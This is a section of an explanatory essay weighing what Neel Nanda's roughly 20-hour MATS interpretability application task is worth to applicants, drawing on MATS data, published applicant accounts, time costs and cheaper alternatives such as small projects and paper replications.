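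AI agents make the results harder to interpret because they can now write the code, run the experiments and draft the report. They were much less able to do this when Nanda designed the task. Nanda allows them because researchers use them too, which is a good reason. If agents do most of the routine work, the task becomes a better test of choosing a question and spotting a false result, the skills Nanda cares about most.

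An agent can also suggest the question and list the limitations. In MATS's research-taste test, the 24 people whom graders marked as having cheated with AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of them, apparently because the mentors knew about the cheating. Nanda allows AI tools, so he can't use cheating as a signal, and he can no longer judge much from a sensible list of limitations, since an agent may have thought of it. An experiment that follows from an odd detail in the candidate's own data is probably better evidence, and so is the sprint, where a partner sees how the candidate works.

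## What the task is worth to applicants who are not selected

Nanda says he tried to design the application so that the time people spend on it is useful even if they aren't selected, because the task is close to real research and lets them find out whether they like the work. The format suggests two more reasons. The deadline gets people to start who might otherwise keep reading papers, and the write-up makes them finish, so they go through a whole project in a few days. Even finding out that you dislike research is useful, and 20 hours is much less time to spend finding out than the first year of a PhD.

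Nanda's advice to newcomers suggests that applicants can gain only limited skill in 20 hours, and probably more in coding and experiments than in research taste. He sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether you did something well. It takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding what to prioritise and when to give up on an idea, and months for coming up with good ideas. In 20 hours, a candidate gets a lot of practice at running experiments, but only two or three chances to change course and usually one choice of problem.

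### What Nanda and MATS report

Nanda says that candidates often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they get done. He has sometimes heard from unsuccessful applicants who enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. He doesn't say how many, and people who hated it had little reason to write to him. Rocket and colleagues similarly say that applicants often see MATS mentors' selection tasks in general as "a fun and useful skill-building exercise". They base this on conversations with past applicants and participants, and the people who got in probably remember the tasks more fondly.

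The closest evidence comes from MATS's 2026 analysis of its general selection process, which found that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have learned from applying, but they have also had months to learn from other things, and the weakest applicants may not come back. Nanda could run a better test on his own stream, where some people apply more than once, by having someone grade their first and second write-ups without knowing which was which. This would at least show whether they had improved.

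There is more evidence about the exploration phase. The median participant rates it at 1.5 to 2.5 times the value of what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five people who went no further than this phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If the phase had about 32 people, as later ones did, about 24 did not reach the research phase, so about a fifth of those found another mentor and at least a third worked on a paper. That is a good outcome for people who were not selected.

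In winter 2023-24, 14 people audited the phase knowing they could not go on to the next one, so they must have expected to learn something. They could also have done the two-week research sprint, but as far as Rocket and colleagues know, none did. The sprint is the part most like the application task, so the auditors' interest is weak evidence about what the task is worth.

Two former trainees describe what they got out of the earlier training phase in testimonials that MATS chose to publish. Jay Bailey, who missed the in-person phase in winter 2022-23, says the training was a great way to test fit and meet capable collaborators, and helped with deciding whether to stay in mechanistic interpretability. Itamar Pres, a trainee in summer 2023, became more confident and more sceptical, and particularly valued the paper critiques, research walkthroughs and feedback, which people who only do the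 application task don't get.

These results can't show that the task itself trains people. Everyone in the exploration phase had already written a submission that Nanda liked, and then had five weeks with partners, talks, a mentor and a stipend. Some would also have had other options without him, since nine of the 23 trainees in MATS's general pool for summer 2026 met its standard.

The papers and jobs of people who finish the whole programme are even weaker evidence about the task, since they also reflect the second selection and Nanda's supervision. Some participants might have done similar work anyway. In winter 2023-24, 37% of MATS participants said that without MATS they would most likely have spent the winter doing alignment research (24% without a mentor and 13% with one). MATS also warns in its analysis that its alumni survey is voluntary and that more successful alumni are more likely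 to answer it.

### What applicants report

Public accounts by applicants are rare. The most detailed is by a successful applicant, and none is by someone who says Nanda rejected their write-up.

*My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application* contains a complete submission from December 2025 and the logbook the applicant kept while working on it. The post opens with a call to apply to Nanda's stream for MATS 12.0, which by MATS's numbering is the winter 2027 programme. Nanda therefore did take separate applications for that programme.

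The applicant wanted to know which training documents cause a sparse autoencoder to split one feature into two. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given document had counted for more in its training. The work took a little over 20 hours on a Thursday, a Friday and the following Monday. The applicant first tried to have Claude do the whole thing, which failed. After six hours, they had only just got the influence-function software to work with the autoencoder. By nine hours, they had lost a lot of time on a question they later realized wasn't the one they cared about. They put this down to stress, because they badly wanted the project to reflect their ability. After 16 hours, they guessed that the same progress would have taken about five hours without the engineering problems.

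Nanda accepted the application although its results were mixed. The documents with the most influence on a feature overlapped a good deal with those that activated it most strongly, but the applicant pointed out that this was partly a product of the method. In the last experiment, the applicant looked for a pattern across 50 pairs of features and didn't find it, although a few pairs looked suggestive.

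The applicant now thinks the project was far too complicated and wishes they had left more time for the write-up. Next time they would spend two hours on each of four ideas and continue with the most promising, although that would use up eight of the 20 hours. Nanda's instructions had told candidates to start with the obvious method and not to rush the write-up. The applicant seems to have learned these things properly only by getting them wrong, which is some evidence that doing the task teaches more than reading about it. But this is one case, and an unusual one, because the applicant could use four GH200s, powerful data-centre chips that most beginners can't get.

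Boris the Brave's project on multiplication is a better example of what can come of publishing a write-up afterwards. About four months after the deadline, he published a short account of it with his code. A commenter read the material closely, suggested improvements and offered to introduce him to possible collaborators. Boris replied that he hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth. By then he had a place at MATS with another mentor, so he didn't need the introductions. No source establishes whether Nanda had rejected him or whether the project helped him get that place. In the sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), he says he "probably learnt a lot personally" from the earlier projects.

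A third applicant did much of the learning before the timed task began. In *August 2025 Review* (2025), the applicant, a blogger, describes working through most of the first two chapters of ARENA, a coding course that Nanda recommends. The blogger rebuilt the language model GPT-2 from scratch, learned to rent graphics processors, and then found Nanda's application a natural next step. But the studying had begun before Nanda announced the round, so Nanda can't take much credit for it.

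None of these applicants mentions getting comments from Nanda on the write-up. A large selection process can give feedback, at least to people who get far enough. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 comparison of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, describes an applicant who reached the third round of the general MATS process and got long, personal feedback, much of it written by a language model, on a work test. Without something similar, a candidate whom Nanda rejects has to guess whether the problem was a dull question, a bug or bad writing. They would still learn from their experiments, but they could easily repeat the mistake that led to their rejection.

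In the same comparison, rejection letters very often advised people to publish their work. Someone who has done Nanda's task has a write-up ready to publish, which most rejected applicants don't get from filling in a form.

### What it costs

No source describes candidates as being paid for their time on the task, although Nanda did pay for the trial he ran in 2022. Twelve to 20 hours would be worth $360 to $600 at the $30 an hour that MATS participants received in 2023-24. The task has also grown since winter 2023-24, when the version quoted by Rocket and colleagues had a target of about ten hours and a maximum of 16.

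An applicant can apply to many other mentors in the same time. The person who applied to 13 of them spent an average of less than two and a half hours on each, and writes in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that they learned from this too. The applications introduced them to several research areas and corrected some of their ideas about what mentors want.

Nobody has published the number of people who apply to Nanda, so the total time applicants spend is uncertain. In winter 2023-24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Nanda took ten people into the research phase, so if that range includes his stream, he had at most about 385 applicants (10 ÷ 0.026). If 385 people spent ten hours each, that was 385 hours for every person who reached the research phase, or about 128 for each of the 30 who got into the training phase. Applicants may well spend more time in total now, because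 the task is longer and MATS as a whole has far more applicants. With 32 places in the exploration phase and eight in the research phase, every 100 applicants who work for 16 hours add 50 hours per exploration place and 200 per research place.

Nanda warns that some people find the competition in the exploration phase very stressful, and the logbook from December 2025 shows that the task can be stressful too. The comparison of rejection letters was written by someone who has received several and thinks rejection can lead people to leave AI safety entirely. A beginner who loses 11 hours to software problems and is then rejected might conclude that they are bad at research, when they have hardly had a chance to do any. Nanda is much less likely to hear from that person than from someone who loved the task.

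### Cheaper ways to get the practice

Nanda advises newcomers who have learned the basics to spend two to four weeks on small, disposable projects of one to five days each, rather than starting with anything like his application. The aim is to get quick practice at running and interpreting experiments, without worrying much about the quality of the idea or the write-up. After that, he recommends sprints of one or two weeks, with a review after each and a public write-up of those that went well.

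His application task is about as long as one of the small projects, but it calls for a good question and a clear write-up, which he tells beginners to leave until later. Someone who has never run an interpretability experiment would probably learn more from three or four small projects than from spending the same time on one application. Someone who has already done a few can benefit more from the task because they will spend less of the 20 hours getting the software to work.

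Aryaman Arora, a PhD student at Stanford who recruits students for interpretability projects, asks for much less. Applicants reproduce a single result from a published paper in a notebook, ideally with fewer than ten blocks of code. They can use a model as small as GPT-2 and have a language model help with the code, and negative results are fine. Arora is mainly interested in what they chose to investigate. Beginners can check their result against the published one, so they can tell without a mentor whether their code works. But they don't have to come up with a hypothesis or decide when to abandon it, and they get little practice at explaining a finding of their own. The position is unpaid, although Stanford students may be able to get course credit or a research assistantship.

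Anyone can do Nanda's task without applying. The application doc is public and includes examples of successful write-ups, so a person could keep to the time limit and then compare their own write-up with those. They would miss the chance of a place and the pressure of a real deadline, although they could set a date with a friend who agrees to read the write-up. They might get more feedback from the friend than from an unsuccessful application. They could also continue past 20 hours if the project was going well, and still submit it in a later round as existing work.
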